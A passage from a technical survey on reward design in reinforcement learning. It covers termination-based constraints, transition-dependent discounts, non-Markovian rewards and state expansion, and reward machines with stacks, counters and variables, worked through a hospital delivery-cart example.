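*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart et al., 2024) uses termination to keep a four-legged robot within its physical limits. At each training step, the algorithm measures how far the robot exceeds limits such as the maximum torque on a joint, and converts the worst violation into a termination probability δ. It then multiplies both the discount γ and the current reward by 1 − δ. The simulation continues, so the robot can learn to recover. For limits that the robot must never break, such as those on knee collisions, δ can reach 1. For the others, the maximum δ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

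On flat ground in simulation, the robot earned an average reward of 683 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5 percent of the time. With a rival method for constrained learning, it earned 593 and exceeded a torque limit 8 percent of the time. When any violation ended the task outright, it earned nothing, probably because a robot with more than 60 limits breaks at least one almost constantly at first.

The method needs rewards that are never negative. Otherwise, an agent that loses 1 per step at γ = 0.9 could avoid a discounted loss of 10 by breaking a rule that ends the task. *SoloParkour* (2024), which reuses the method, therefore adds 0.5 to the reward at each step and sets the result to 0 if it is still negative.

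Termination cannot replace a limit on average cost. In the earlier example with one state, the agent takes a risky action worth 1 with probability p and should settle at p = 0.3. If every risky step triggers termination with probability δ, the return is

V = p(1 − δ) / (1 − γ + γδp).

For any δ below 1, this rises with p, so the agent should always take the risk. At δ = 1, every policy has value 0. No value of δ makes p = 0.3 the best choice. This limitation matters little for Chane-Sane and colleagues' purpose, because they want the robot to avoid violations at every step, not to use up an allowed amount of them.

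### What variable discounts add

Let A be a stop for recharging and B a delivery. The hospital wants the cart to recharge before a delivery and not after it, so it ranks A, B above B, A. It also prefers two deliveries to two recharging stops, so it ranks B, B above A, A. With a constant γ below 1, the first preference requires

R(A) + γR(B) > R(B) + γR(A), which gives R(A) > R(B).

The second requires (1 + γ)R(B) > (1 + γ)R(A), so R(B) > R(A), which contradicts the first. No Markov reward with a constant discount below 1 satisfies both.

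If the discount depends on the action, the return of a two-step sequence x, y is R(x) + γ(x)R(y). For example, suppose that R(A) = 0.5, R(B) = 1, γ(A) = 0.9 and γ(B) = 0.5.

| Sequence | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 | 1.4 |
| B, A | 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 | 1.25 |
| B, B | 1 + 0.5 × 1 | 1.5 |
| A, A | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.95 |

Both preferences now hold. The numbers fit the interpretation of discounting as possible termination, since a cart that has just recharged will probably still be running at the next step, whereas one that has just made a delivery may have a flat battery. A varying discount can also express the ranking AA, BA, AB, BB, which the section on trajectories showed no constant discount can express. Rewards of 1 for A and 0.5 for B, with discounts of 0.6 after A and 0.95 after B, give returns of 1.6, 1.45, 1.3 and 0.975, respectively.

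Variable discounts also let Markov rewards express more rankings of policies. With a constant discount, no Markov reward could express the earlier ranking, which put lift out and ramp back first, then ramp both ways, then ramp out and lift back, and lift both ways last. Suppose instead that the outward trip has no reward, with a discount of 0.9 for the lift and 0.1 for the ramp, and that the return trip has a reward of 1 for the ramp and −1 for the lift, with a discount of 0.9 for both. The four policies are then worth 4.74, 0.11, −0.11 and −4.74, in the order that the hospital wants. The outward lift's discount of 0.9 preserves most of the value of what follows, which helps if the return trip is good and hurts if it is bad. Variable discounts allow sixteen of the cart's 24 strict rankings, compared with eight for constant discounts.

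Choosing the discount for each transition gives Alice some control over the transitions themselves. Lowering a discount from 0.9 to 0.5 has the same effect as keeping it at 0.9 and sending the agent to a final state, with no further reward, 44 percent of the time. The set of occupancy measures is no longer fixed, because her discounts change how much each visit counts. The linear program that builds a reward still works once she has chosen the discounts. If she solves for the rewards and discounts together, the constraints are no longer linear, because the unknowns multiply each other.

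### What they cannot do

Variable discounts do not help with the separate-routes rule. The value of a policy satisfies

V(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ(s, a, s′) V(s′)].

Because the discount is never negative, raising the value of a later state cannot lower the value of an earlier one. A change of action that helps in one state therefore doesn't lower the value of any other, and policy improvement works as before. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) proves a policy improvement theorem for discounts that vary with time as well as with the transition. For discounts that depend only on the transition and stay below 1, the earlier proof that exclusive-or is inexpressible still holds without changes. That proof also accounts for the cart's eight missing rankings, which all put either the two separate-routes policies or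 the two same-route policies in the top two places.

A negative "discount" would solve the problem, but a negative number cannot be a probability of continuing, and taking the ramp would be worth more when the return after it was lower. In the last example, changing the outward ramp's discount from 0.1 to −0.9 makes the two separate-routes policies worth 4.74 and 0.50, and the two forbidden ones worth −0.50 and −4.74.

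Bowling and colleagues state this limit as an exact condition. A Markov reward with a transition-dependent discount can represent preferences over gambles on finite histories if and only if those preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility and one further axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Under this axiom, putting the same transition t before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, that depends only on t. For a constant discount, the factor must be the same for every transition.

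### Reasonable preferences that no constant discount fits

It is possible to accept that variable discounts express more and still doubt that anyone needs them. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that ordinary-looking preferences do. A walker follows a cliff forever along a high, middle or low path, and can jump down one level at a time but never climb back. The designer assigns these utilities:

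| Walk | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 |
| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 |
| Start on the middle path, jump down at once | 80 |
| Start on the middle path, jump down one step later | 70 |
| Start on the high path, jump down twice at once | 70 |
| Start on the high path, do the same one step later | 60 |

With a constant γ, the fourth and fifth rows fix the reward for a step along the middle path at 70 − 80γ, and the last two rows fix the reward for a step along the high path at 60 − 70γ. The middle path's reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), so staying on that path forever is worth more than staying on the high path. At γ = 0.9, staying on the middle path is worth −20 and staying on the high path is worth −30, but the designer wanted 0 and 50. Variable discounts reproduce all seven utilities. For example, a step along the high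 path gets a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, so staying there is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50.

A constant discount can also give the high path the right utility if the environment gains a final state. With γ at 0.9, each step along that path would need a 44 percent chance of ending the walk. This is mathematically equivalent to discounting the path more heavily, but the designer would be describing a danger that does not exist in order to express a preference.

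Pitis derives the general form from seven axioms. Four of them are the usual conditions for expected utility. The most important of the others is *dynamic consistency*, which requires an agent to rank plans for the future the same way just before an action and just after it. The utilities before and after the action then represent the same preferences over gambles, so one must be a positive affine map of the other:

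U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)],

where Π is the plan that follows. The intercept of this map is the reward and its slope is the discount. Nothing in the argument makes the slope the same for every action.

The slope, or "discount", can also exceed 1, as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering. Suppose a walker who tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle one half of the time, and then jumps down at once for a utility of 80. With a reward of 25 and a discount of 1.2, the utility U of this plan satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. A walk that never slipped would have an infinite return, but its probability is zero. Chen and Allen also allow discounts above 1, but they require the discount weights along every trajectory to have a bounded sum, which rules out this example. They present the discount as a way to change the optimal policy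 without changing the rewards. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* goes further and makes the discount a state variable with its own equation because, according to its 2026 text, economists often need discounts that depend on the state.

If only the best policy matters, a constant discount is always enough. For preferences that satisfy the axioms and any γ below 1, Pitis proves that exactly one reward reproduces the optimal utilities:

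R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ E[U*(s′)].

In the cliff example, this reward correctly sends the walker down to the low path. But it ranks the middle path above the high one, so it would steer a walker that never learns to jump onto the wrong path.

### Objectives with different discount factors

A stronger case against a single constant discount arises when a designer combines objectives with different discount factors. Skalse and Abate's theorem on weighted sums does not cover this case, but Pitis (2023) analyzes it in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*.

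In Pitis's example, an agent with a single state can either work or play at each step. Playing earns 0.5 on an objective with a discount factor of 0.5, and working earns 0.3 on another with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two returns.

| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
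| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Judged from today, playing tomorrow would gain 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and lose 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so working tomorrow is better. But when tomorrow comes, playing gains 0.5 and loses 0.3, so the agent plays again. The same thing happens every day, and the agent ends up following the worst plan in the table.

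With one state and a constant discount, a Markov reward cannot make the best plan uniquely optimal. Always playing is optimal if playing earns more, always working is optimal if working earns more, and every plan ties if the rewards are equal.

Pitis proves a general impossibility theorem from axioms. The individual and combined preferences must satisfy expected utility and dynamic consistency, and the combined preference must be indifferent whenever every objective is. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is then a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. If two futures differ by Δ₁ on the first objective and Δ₂ on the second, discounting each objective separately makes the difference worth w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂ one step earlier, while a single discount γ for the combined preference makes it worth γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂). These agree for all pairs of futures only if γ₁ = γ₂ = γ. Discounts that depend on the state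 and action don't help, because they would still have to match at every step.

The agent can fix this by multiplying the weight of objective i by γᵢ/γ after each step, where γ is the discount it uses for the total. Once the state includes these weights, one extra number per objective, the combined reward is Markov again. In the example, with γ = 0.9, the weight of work stays at 1 and the weight of play falls to 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 after one step. Playing is then worth 0.28, less than the 0.30 for working, so the agent plays once and works from then on. Its return is 3.20, as planned.

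This makes the agent consistent by having it follow the first day's preferences permanently. On every later day, an agent that started afresh would choose to play once more. Pitis regards this as a serious objection when the objectives belong to people, since one generation would bind all later ones. The paper's compromise, *historical discounting*, mixes a fraction of the original weights back in at every step. If the fraction is 5 percent, the agent in the example still plays once and then works, but the first day's preferences gradually lose influence, so the agent can respond if people's priorities change.

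## Rewards that depend on history and the expansion of the state

The running total for cautious agents and the changing weights for mixed discount factors both add memory to the state. The same method works for many other rewards that depend on the past, provided someone can work out what the agent has to remember.

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove made this method systematic in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). They start from a *decision process with non-Markovian rewards*. It has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary decision process, but the reward at step t is a function R(s₀, s₁, …, sₜ) of the sequence of states so far. Policies may also depend on this sequence, and a policy's value is still its expected discounted sum of rewards.

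Many everyday instructions have this form. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) give the example of a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Their smaller example amounts to a robot trying to enter a room. One action gets it inside with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.5, and once inside it can stay or leave. It receives a reward of 1 the first time it is inside and nothing afterwards. No Markov reward can reproduce this, because a robot rewarded for being inside is rewarded again at every step it stays, and a robot rewarded for entering is rewarded again whenever it leaves and comes back.

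### Pairing each state with a memory

One extra bit, which records whether the robot has already been inside, solves the problem. In general, the translation into an ordinary process has four steps:

1. Choose a memory m with a starting value m₀ and a fixed rule that updates it after each transition.
2. Make every pair (s, m) an *expanded state*. The move from (s, m) to (s′, m′) has its original probability P(s′ | s, a) if m′ is the updated memory, and probability 0 otherwise.
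3. Give each expanded state the reward that the original process pays for the histories leading to it.
4. Solve the expanded process with any standard algorithm. To use the solution, keep the memory up to date and take the action that the solution assigns to the current pair.

In the room example, this gives four expanded states, and only "inside for the first time" has a reward. At γ = 0.9, the value V of the better action satisfies V = 0.9(0.5 + 0.5V), so V ≈ 0.82. The other action is worth 0.47.

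Thiébaux and colleagues call an ordinary process equivalent to the original one if each expanded state corresponds to one original state and four conditions hold:

- The starting expanded state corresponds to the original start state.
- Each expanded state offers the same actions as its original state.
- If the original process can move from s to s′, every copy of s leads to exactly one copy of s′, with the same probability under each action.
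- Along matching sequences, both processes pay the same reward at every step.

Under the first three conditions, each possible history matches exactly one sequence of expanded states, and the two have the same probability. The fourth condition makes their rewards equal, so matching policies have the same value. An agent needs no memory to act optimally in an ordinary process. Rens and Raskin (2020) therefore conclude in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* that when a finite automaton determines the rewards, an agent can act optimally with no more memory than the automaton has.

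### How much to remember

Suppose the hospital rewards a delivery if someone requested it within the last three steps. The agent only has to know whether the latest request came one, two, three or more than three steps ago, so each original state needs at most four copies. Now suppose the hospital rewards a delivery only if someone made a request *exactly* three steps ago. The agent must then remember whether there was a request at each of the last three steps, which takes 2³ = 8 copies. With ten steps instead of three, the first rule needs at most 11 copies and the second needs 1,024.

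Small differences in how a task is worded can greatly change how much computation it takes to solve. Thiébaux and colleagues prove that an expansion is as small as possible exactly when the agent can reach every expanded state and no two copies of the same state earn identical rewards on all possible continuations. Copies that do earn identical rewards can be merged. For some rewards, even the smallest expansion is exponentially larger than the original process.

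### The separate-routes rule with one remembered trip

The separate-routes rule becomes expressible if the ward's state records which route the cart arrived by and each return by the other route earns a reward of 1. Both acceptable policies then earn 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 4.74, and the two forbidden ones earn 0.

The earlier impossibility proof no longer applies, because in the expanded process each of the four policies takes a return trip that none of the others takes. "Lift after arriving by lift" and "lift after arriving by ramp" are now separate entries in the occupancy measure, so the designer can reward each one independently. A Markov reward function on the expanded process can therefore express all 24 strict rankings of the four policies.

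However, expanding the state also gives the cart new policies that the hospital's list does not cover. For example, the cart could flip a coin at the store to choose its route out and always return by the other route. This policy also earns 4.74, but it sends clean linen through the lift on some rounds and used linen on others, which the infection rule was meant to prevent. The reward expresses the task over the original four policies but does not rule out this behavior.

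A better reward is possible here if the store's state also records the last route. The reward is 1 whenever a trip uses a different route from the trip before. The two acceptable policies then have a value of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, while the coin-flipping cart has a value of 6.87. Only a cart that alternates between lift and ramp on every trip can reach 9, so the hospital would accept every optimal run. However, the process grows from two states and four deterministic policies to five states and 32 policies. A designer who enlarges the state should therefore restate the task for the larger set of policies, not just check the old list.

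### Paying an agent that lacks the memory

Alice might keep the record of past trips herself and pay Bob for each return by the other route, while Bob still sees only his location. Let x be the probability that he takes the lift out and y the probability that he takes it back. His value is

4.74 × [x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y].

Both acceptable policies still have the highest value, so Bob can behave optimally without memory, even though the reward requires it. Learning is less straightforward because standard algorithms assume that an action's value depends only on the current state, whereas the value of taking the ramp at the ward depends on what Bob does at the store. If he flips a fair coin at both ends, he earns 2.37, only half of what he could. The lift and the ramp then look equally good in both places, and changing his behavior in only one place would not help.

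In other tasks, the agent can't act well without the memory. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2020) describe a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. If the robot's state omits earlier requests, it may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how much effort making coffee takes. Alice can avoid both problems by including the memory in the state Bob sees, if she knows what the memory should contain.

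### Histories, formulas and automata

The simplest way to add memory to the state is to include the entire history. Wang and Li (2025) prove in *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* that any history-dependent decision process becomes Markov when the history itself is the state. But after 20 trips the cart has more than a million possible histories. It also never returns to the same expanded state within a run, so a learner that treats each state separately cannot apply what it learned on one trip to the next.

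Bacchus and colleagues describe rewards in *temporal logic*, which extends ordinary logic with words such as "previously" and "since". The designer attaches a number to each formula, and the reward at any moment is the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of the history so far. Such formulas need little memory, however long the history, because one can update their truth values step by step. For example, "the door has stayed shut since the alarm" is true now if the alarm is sounding now, or if the door is shut now and the whole statement was true one step ago.

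Researchers have based several translations on this idea. The 1996 method first works out which parts of the formulas can still matter in each state, which can take exponential time, and then builds an expansion that is meant to be minimal. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) instead add a *temporal variable* for each part of a formula to a compact description of the environment. This expansion is larger, but the solver never lists its states one by one and can often ignore variables that turn out not to matter.

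Thiébaux and colleagues use formulas about the future and a technique called *progression*. Each expanded state records the reward instructions that still apply. For the room, the instruction is "reward the first time the robot is inside". It stays the same while the robot is outside and disappears after the reward. A request to the cart adds "reward a delivery within the next three steps", which becomes "within the next two steps", then "at the next step", and then lapses. The solver can build these states as needed instead of all in advance.

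The disadvantage of progression is that it does not check which futures are possible. If the cart can't reach a ward in time, it still tracks the request until the deadline passes. Thiébaux and colleagues call the result *blind minimal*, meaning that it merges two copies of a state only if they earn the same rewards on every conceivable continuation, including impossible ones.

Gretton, Price and Thiébaux (2012) measured these trade-offs in *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards*, using four hand-built environments with up to 12 true-or-false variables. The table shows three types of reward, and n is the number of variables.

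| What earns the reward | Copies of each state in the smallest expansion | Fastest method | Slowest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variables are true together for the first time | A constant number | Temporal variables, with a check for unreachable states | 1996 minimal expansion |
| The variables become true in a set order from the start | Proportional to n | Progression | Temporal variables |
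| All variables were true n steps ago | About 2ⁿ | Temporal variables | 1996 minimal expansion |

Temporal variables were nearly always the fastest method until they ran out of memory, which happened in the last row for larger n. Progression did best on long sequences because it handles events one at a time, while the other methods split the formula into parts and then have to recover the order. Gretton and colleagues also found that the 1996 method does not always produce a minimal expansion. When several conditions carried the same reward, it recorded which ones had held, although only the total reward mattered. In one test, its expansion grew in proportion to the number of conditions, whereas progression never more than tripled the size of the original process.

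Finite automata are a third source of memory. An automaton has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them as events occur, so its current state can serve as m. Reward machines, the subject of the next section, are finite automata. Automata can track some patterns that the logic of Bacchus and colleagues cannot describe, such as whether an unbroken run of deliveries has even length. Neither automata nor that logic can express a reward for a robot taking equal numbers of steps to the left and right over an unlimited time, because that requires a counter with no upper limit.

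### Learning what to remember

All these translations require the designer to know the reward rule. Gaon and Brafman consider an agent that has to discover it. The agent stores its histories, marks those that ended in a reward, and looks for an automaton that accepts exactly the marked ones. It then adds the automaton's state to its own and continues with ordinary reinforcement learning, revising the automaton when new experience contradicts it.

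Gaon and Brafman tried two ways of finding the automaton. *State merging* arranges the stored histories in a tree and merges branches if the evidence shows no difference between them. *L\**, a classic algorithm, learns the automaton through queries about whether particular histories earn the reward, and the agent answers each query by trying to reproduce the history. They prove that the L\* version converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if a finite automaton can describe the reward, the underlying learning algorithm converges, and the agent keeps trying every action with at least some fixed probability.

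Whether L\* or state merging worked better depended on the environment. One test had a single state and gave a reward for choosing action 1 four times in a row and then action 3. An ordinary learner received no reward because its final policy repeated one action forever. L\* did much better than state merging. In another test, a robot on a slippery five-by-five grid received a reward for picking fruit after cleaning up all the stains. When the robot learned with R-max, an algorithm that favors untried actions, L\* made no significant progress because the robot could rarely reproduce the history that L\* needed. State merging reached a good policy after about 8 million steps, compared with 2 million for a robot given the correct automaton at the start.

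L\* is easier to use if the agent already knows the transition probabilities. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, use these probabilities to compute the actions most likely to produce each history that the algorithm queries.

More data does not help if the agent never acts in a way that would separate two possible rewards. For example, suppose the cart always goes out by the lift. A reward for returning by the ramp is Markov, and a reward for returning by whichever route it did not take out is not, but both give the same value on every recorded trip. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove that in such cases the relative probability of the two explanations stays at its starting value, however many records there are. This can happen even if the agent visits every memory state. Their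 algorithm checks whether a given way of acting can separate two models and, if not, finds an experiment that would. For the cart, a single outward trip by the ramp followed by a return is enough.

### Is every task Markov in the right state?

A common reply to the impossibility results is that they only show that the state was poorly chosen. Wang and Li's theorem supports this reply for rewards that depend on history, and Gaon and Brafman write that adding information to the state always works except in pathological cases. The reply is correct for the separate-routes rule, the isolation ward and the coffee robot, where the remaining difficulty is finding a memory small enough to use.

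But some tasks do not depend on history in this way. If G(h) is the return that any reward, Markov or not, assigns to a complete history h, the value of a policy is

V(π) = Σₕ Pr(h | π) G(h).

For infinitely long histories, an integral replaces the sum. Memory lets the designer choose G much more freely, but V is still linear in the probabilities of the histories, so rewards that depend on history still cannot express tasks that are nonlinear in those probabilities.

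Suppose a hospital runs many identical carts on the same policy and assigns each one permanently to the east or west wing by a coin flip. The hospital wants the carts to use the lift in one wing and the ramp in the other, in either arrangement, so that a broken lift never stops all deliveries. Each cart sees only one wing, so its history contains only one of the two choices. A policy's value is the average of what its choice earns in the east and what its choice earns in the west. The values of the two acceptable policies therefore add up to the same total as those of the two forbidden ones, as in the original exclusive-or proof. Remembering the cart's own past cannot help here, because no single history shows whether the carts in the two wings behave differently.

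A Markov reward function cannot express the limit on average cost or the goal of spreading average visits evenly, and the reason is the same for both. Adding memory to the state helps only with the versions of these tasks that apply to a single run.

A defender of the reply could treat the whole fleet as one agent, whose state includes what every cart has done. It is then easy to write a reward for using different routes in the two wings. This works, but it redefines a run instead of adding memory to the old one, and the learner must now control all the carts together. The reward could even depend on the agent's policy. Every task would then have a reward, 1 for an acceptable policy and 0 for any other, but this reward only repeats the list of acceptable policies that Alice was trying to translate.

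## Reward machines and what they can express

The extra memory is often the current state of a small finite automaton called a *reward machine*. This state records the agent's progress on its task and helps determine the reward for each step.

### How a reward machine works

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, build the machine from these parts:

- a finite set of machine states, including an initial state u₀ and possibly some terminal states, which end the task;
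- a *labelling function* L(s, a, s′), which lists the relevant events at each step in the environment, such as "coffee" or "office";
- a transition function δᵤ, which gives the next machine state, u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′));
- a reward output. In a *simple* reward machine, this is a number that depends on the machine state and the labels. In the general form, each machine state has its own Markov reward function, so the reward can also depend on details that no label mentions.

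The running example is a robot that should bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine for this task has two non-terminal states, u₀ for "no coffee yet" and u₁ for "has coffee". In u₀, the label "coffee" moves the machine to u₁. In u₁, the label "office" ends the task with a reward of 1. In either state, the label "decoration" ends the task with a reward of 0. In all other cases, the machine stays in its current state and the reward is 0.

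Suppose the robot starts in a corridor with the office at one end and the kitchen at the other. The table shows the robot's first five steps.

| Step | Robot enters | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office | office | stays in u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | Corridor | none | stays in u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | Kitchen | coffee | u₀ to u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | Corridor | none | stays in u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | Office | office | u₁ to end | 1 |

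The robot makes the same move from the corridor into the office at steps 1 and 5 but earns a reward only at step 5, so the reward is not Markov in the robot's location. It is Markov in the *product* of the environment and the machine, whose states are pairs (s, u). This product is the expansion described in the previous section, with the machine state as the memory and δᵤ as the rule that updates it, so any standard algorithm can learn in it.

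With three locations and two working states, the example has six location-state pairs. In the corridor, the robot should head for the kitchen in u₀ and for the office in u₁. At γ = 0.9, this policy has a value of 0.9² = 0.81 from the start. The best stationary policy that depends only on location chooses between the two rooms with equal probability in the corridor, and has a value of 0.57.

### What finitely many states can express

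A *regular expression* is a pattern built from single events by putting them in sequence, choosing between them, or repeating them any number of times. Toro Icarte and colleagues state that a reward machine can express a history-dependent reward if the only thing about the past that affects the reward is which regular expressions, from a finite set, the history matches. No reward machine can express a reward that depends on anything else about the past. An ordinary Markov reward needs only one machine state.

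Regular patterns cover many everyday instructions. A machine can contain loops, which let it reward a robot for patrolling four rooms forever, and it can allow errands in any order. If a robot must collect coffee and mail in either order before going to the office, the machine needs four working states, one for each combination of items the robot may already have. With n items it needs 2ⁿ, so flexible instructions can require large machines.

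The separate-routes rule needs only three states, which record whether the cart has yet to make a trip, last went by lift or last went by ramp. Together with the cart's location, they give the five expanded states found earlier.

A reward machine can count how often the agent has reached a state if the count has an upper limit. Three machine states are enough to reward every third delivery, and eleven are enough to reward only the first ten. Toro Icarte and colleagues list counting among the things a reward machine cannot do, which is true only of counts without an upper limit.

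The labels also limit what a reward machine can express, because the machine's memory changes only in response to them. If the labels include "store" and "ward" but not "lift" and "ramp", the machine can't express the separate-routes rule however many states it has, because it would be in the same state whichever route the cart had taken. A designer therefore has to decide in advance which events could matter and write code that detects them.

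### Learning from steps the agent did not take

After a step from s to s′, an agent that knows the machine can calculate what reward and next machine state would have followed from every machine state, and learn from all of these cases. For example, if the robot wanders into the office before it has found any coffee, it also learns how to reach the office once it has some. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these extra experiences still converges to an optimal policy.

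They tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints that earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. With the extra experiences, the robot completed about nine laps per episode by the end of training. The same learning algorithm without the extra experiences did no better than random behavior after 30 million steps.

The gain was large because a robot that is trying to reach one end often reaches the other by accident. In another task, the robot had to pass a series of points and was rewarded only at the last one. The extra experiences helped a little there, but unreliably. They also require more computation, since the agent makes one update per machine state at every step.

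### A task that no finite machine can express

Suppose the hospital's cart leaves the store and makes any number of trips by lift or ramp. When the hospital calls it back, it must retrace its trips in reverse order, using the same route for each. Suppose also that a reward machine with N states expresses this task, meaning that a correct way back always gives a higher return than a wrong one.

Choose m large enough that 2ᵐ is greater than N. There are 2ᵐ ways to make m trips, so at least two of them, p and q, leave the machine in the same state. They also leave the cart in the same place. Let p⁻ and q⁻ be the correct ways back from p and q. After the call, the cart earns the same rewards on p⁻ whether it went out by p or by q, because neither the machine state nor the location records the difference. Let B(p⁻) be the discounted sum of those rewards, and define B(q⁻) in the same way. The rewards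 from before the call cancel, as they did in the isolation-ward example, which leaves two demands:

- after p, B(p⁻) must be greater than B(q⁻);
- after q, B(q⁻) must be greater than B(p⁻).

These contradict each other, so no reward machine expresses the task, whatever its size and whatever the discount factor.

The proof assumes an unlimited number of trips. If episodes have a fixed maximum length, a finite environment has only finitely many histories, so a finite machine can express any reward on them. But the machine may have to be very large. To retrace ten trips, it must distinguish 1,024 outward journeys, and to retrace twenty, more than a million. Other tasks beyond regular patterns need much smaller machines. For example, if the cart has to make as many deliveries as it received requests, the machine only needs to store a number, so its size grows in proportion to the largest number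 allowed.

### Adding a stack

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives the machine a *stack*, a list in which the machine can read, add or remove symbols only at the top. The main example is a robot that finds a treasure in a maze and must leave by the path it came in on. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in. On the way out, the top symbol shows which move to undo next, and the machine removes that symbol once the robot has undone the move.

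Reward machines with a stack can recognize *deterministic context-free* patterns, which include nested structures such as matching brackets. However, the product of the environment and the machine is large, because each of its states includes the contents of the stack. If the stack records a path of up to 20 moves, each in one of four directions, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks.

Varricchione and colleagues therefore also consider agents that see only the top k symbols. An agent that sees one symbol in the maze has just five cases to distinguish, one for each direction and one for an empty stack. The machine still uses the whole stack to calculate rewards.

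The test of whether the top k symbols are enough starts by solving the problem with the whole stack visible. It then compares situations that share the same location, machine state and top k symbols. If situations that match in this way always have the same value and the same optimal actions, the agent can act optimally without seeing the rest of the stack.

The condition on values is stricter than necessary. Suppose only the last step out of the maze earns a reward of 1, and two robots stand in the same place with the same top symbol. At γ = 0.9, the value is 0.81 for a robot with three steps left and 0.53 for one with seven, yet both should make the same move. Situations that look the same to the agent only need to share an optimal action. The condition is also of limited practical use, since checking it requires solving the large problem, which the short view is meant to avoid.

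Sometimes the hidden symbols matter. In a test called PaintWorld, the stack holds between one and five paint stains, and the agent orders soap to clean them. An order of i units costs i/(i + 1), so a single order of five costs 0.83, while five orders of one cost 2.5. The agent should therefore order exactly as much as it needs, but an agent that sees only two symbols cannot distinguish two stains from five. Agents that saw more symbols did better, and only the one that saw all five was optimal.

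The agent that saw only the top symbol of the stack learned to solve mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, while the agent that saw the whole stack solved only the 5 × 5 maze. In principle the second agent can do at least as well, but it had to learn about far more cases in the same number of episodes.

Varricchione and colleagues also compared the stack with a recurrent neural network, which has its own memory. The agent had to touch eight numbered balls, then touch an "even" or "odd" ball for each of them in reverse order. On the larger of two maps, the agent with the stack learned to do this consistently, while the agent with the recurrent network did not improve. The recurrent network had to learn what to remember, whereas the designer had already specified this for the agent with the stack.

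### Adding counters

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) uses counters instead of a stack. At each transition, the machine can add a fixed amount to a counter or subtract one, and test whether a counter is zero. In one example, the agent must see the letter A some number of times, then B once, then C exactly as often as it saw A. The counter goes up with each A and down with each C, and the agent gets its reward when the counter returns to zero.

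A machine with a single counter is weaker than one with a stack, which can simulate a counter by storing identical symbols. A machine with two counters can simulate any computer program, but this doesn't rule out a more expressive reward machine, because a reward is due at every step and the program must therefore finish quickly.

The maze shows how slow a simulation can be. To store a path, a counting automaton can treat the four directions as the digits of a number in base 4. But it can add only fixed amounts, so recording one more move can take exponentially many additions. When Varricchione and colleagues tried this with ordinary Q-learning, the counting agent solved only the 5 × 5 maze, and it solved none when it also learned from every possible counter value. They think episodes hit a limit on computing time before the agent could finish, so their result is better evidence about this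 way of storing a path than about counters in general.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that any counting automaton for a task like retracing needs a number of counter values that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Bester and colleagues give a much lower general bound, in which each counter is at most the episode length times the largest amount the machine can add. That bound assumes one update per step, but an automaton that retraces paths has to make many between steps.

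Counters work well for tasks that depend on counting. Bester and colleagues tested a task in which a robot collects a random number of mail items, makes one coffee for each and delivers everything. Their automaton needs two counters and three working states regardless of how much mail there is, while an equivalent reward machine needs a separate state for every combination of stage and count.

This makes the task easier to describe but not necessarily easier to learn. The counter values are part of the state that the agent sees, so the product is about as large as with the reward machine. In a letter task similar to the one above, the counting agent needed fewer samples than agents with reward machines. But those agents needed a separate machine and a separate policy for each possible number of letters, so part of the difference came from training one policy instead of several.

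### Adding variables

*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) builds on a language that engineers use to check the behavior of running programs. A specification in this language can store an observed value and refer to it later. For example, it can require a robot that has moved north by some distance to move south by the same distance next, without listing the possible distances.

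This language can express all regular patterns and some non-regular ones, but nobody has determined exactly which. The monitor that checks the specification can have infinitely many states, in which case the usual convergence guarantees for Q-learning do not apply.

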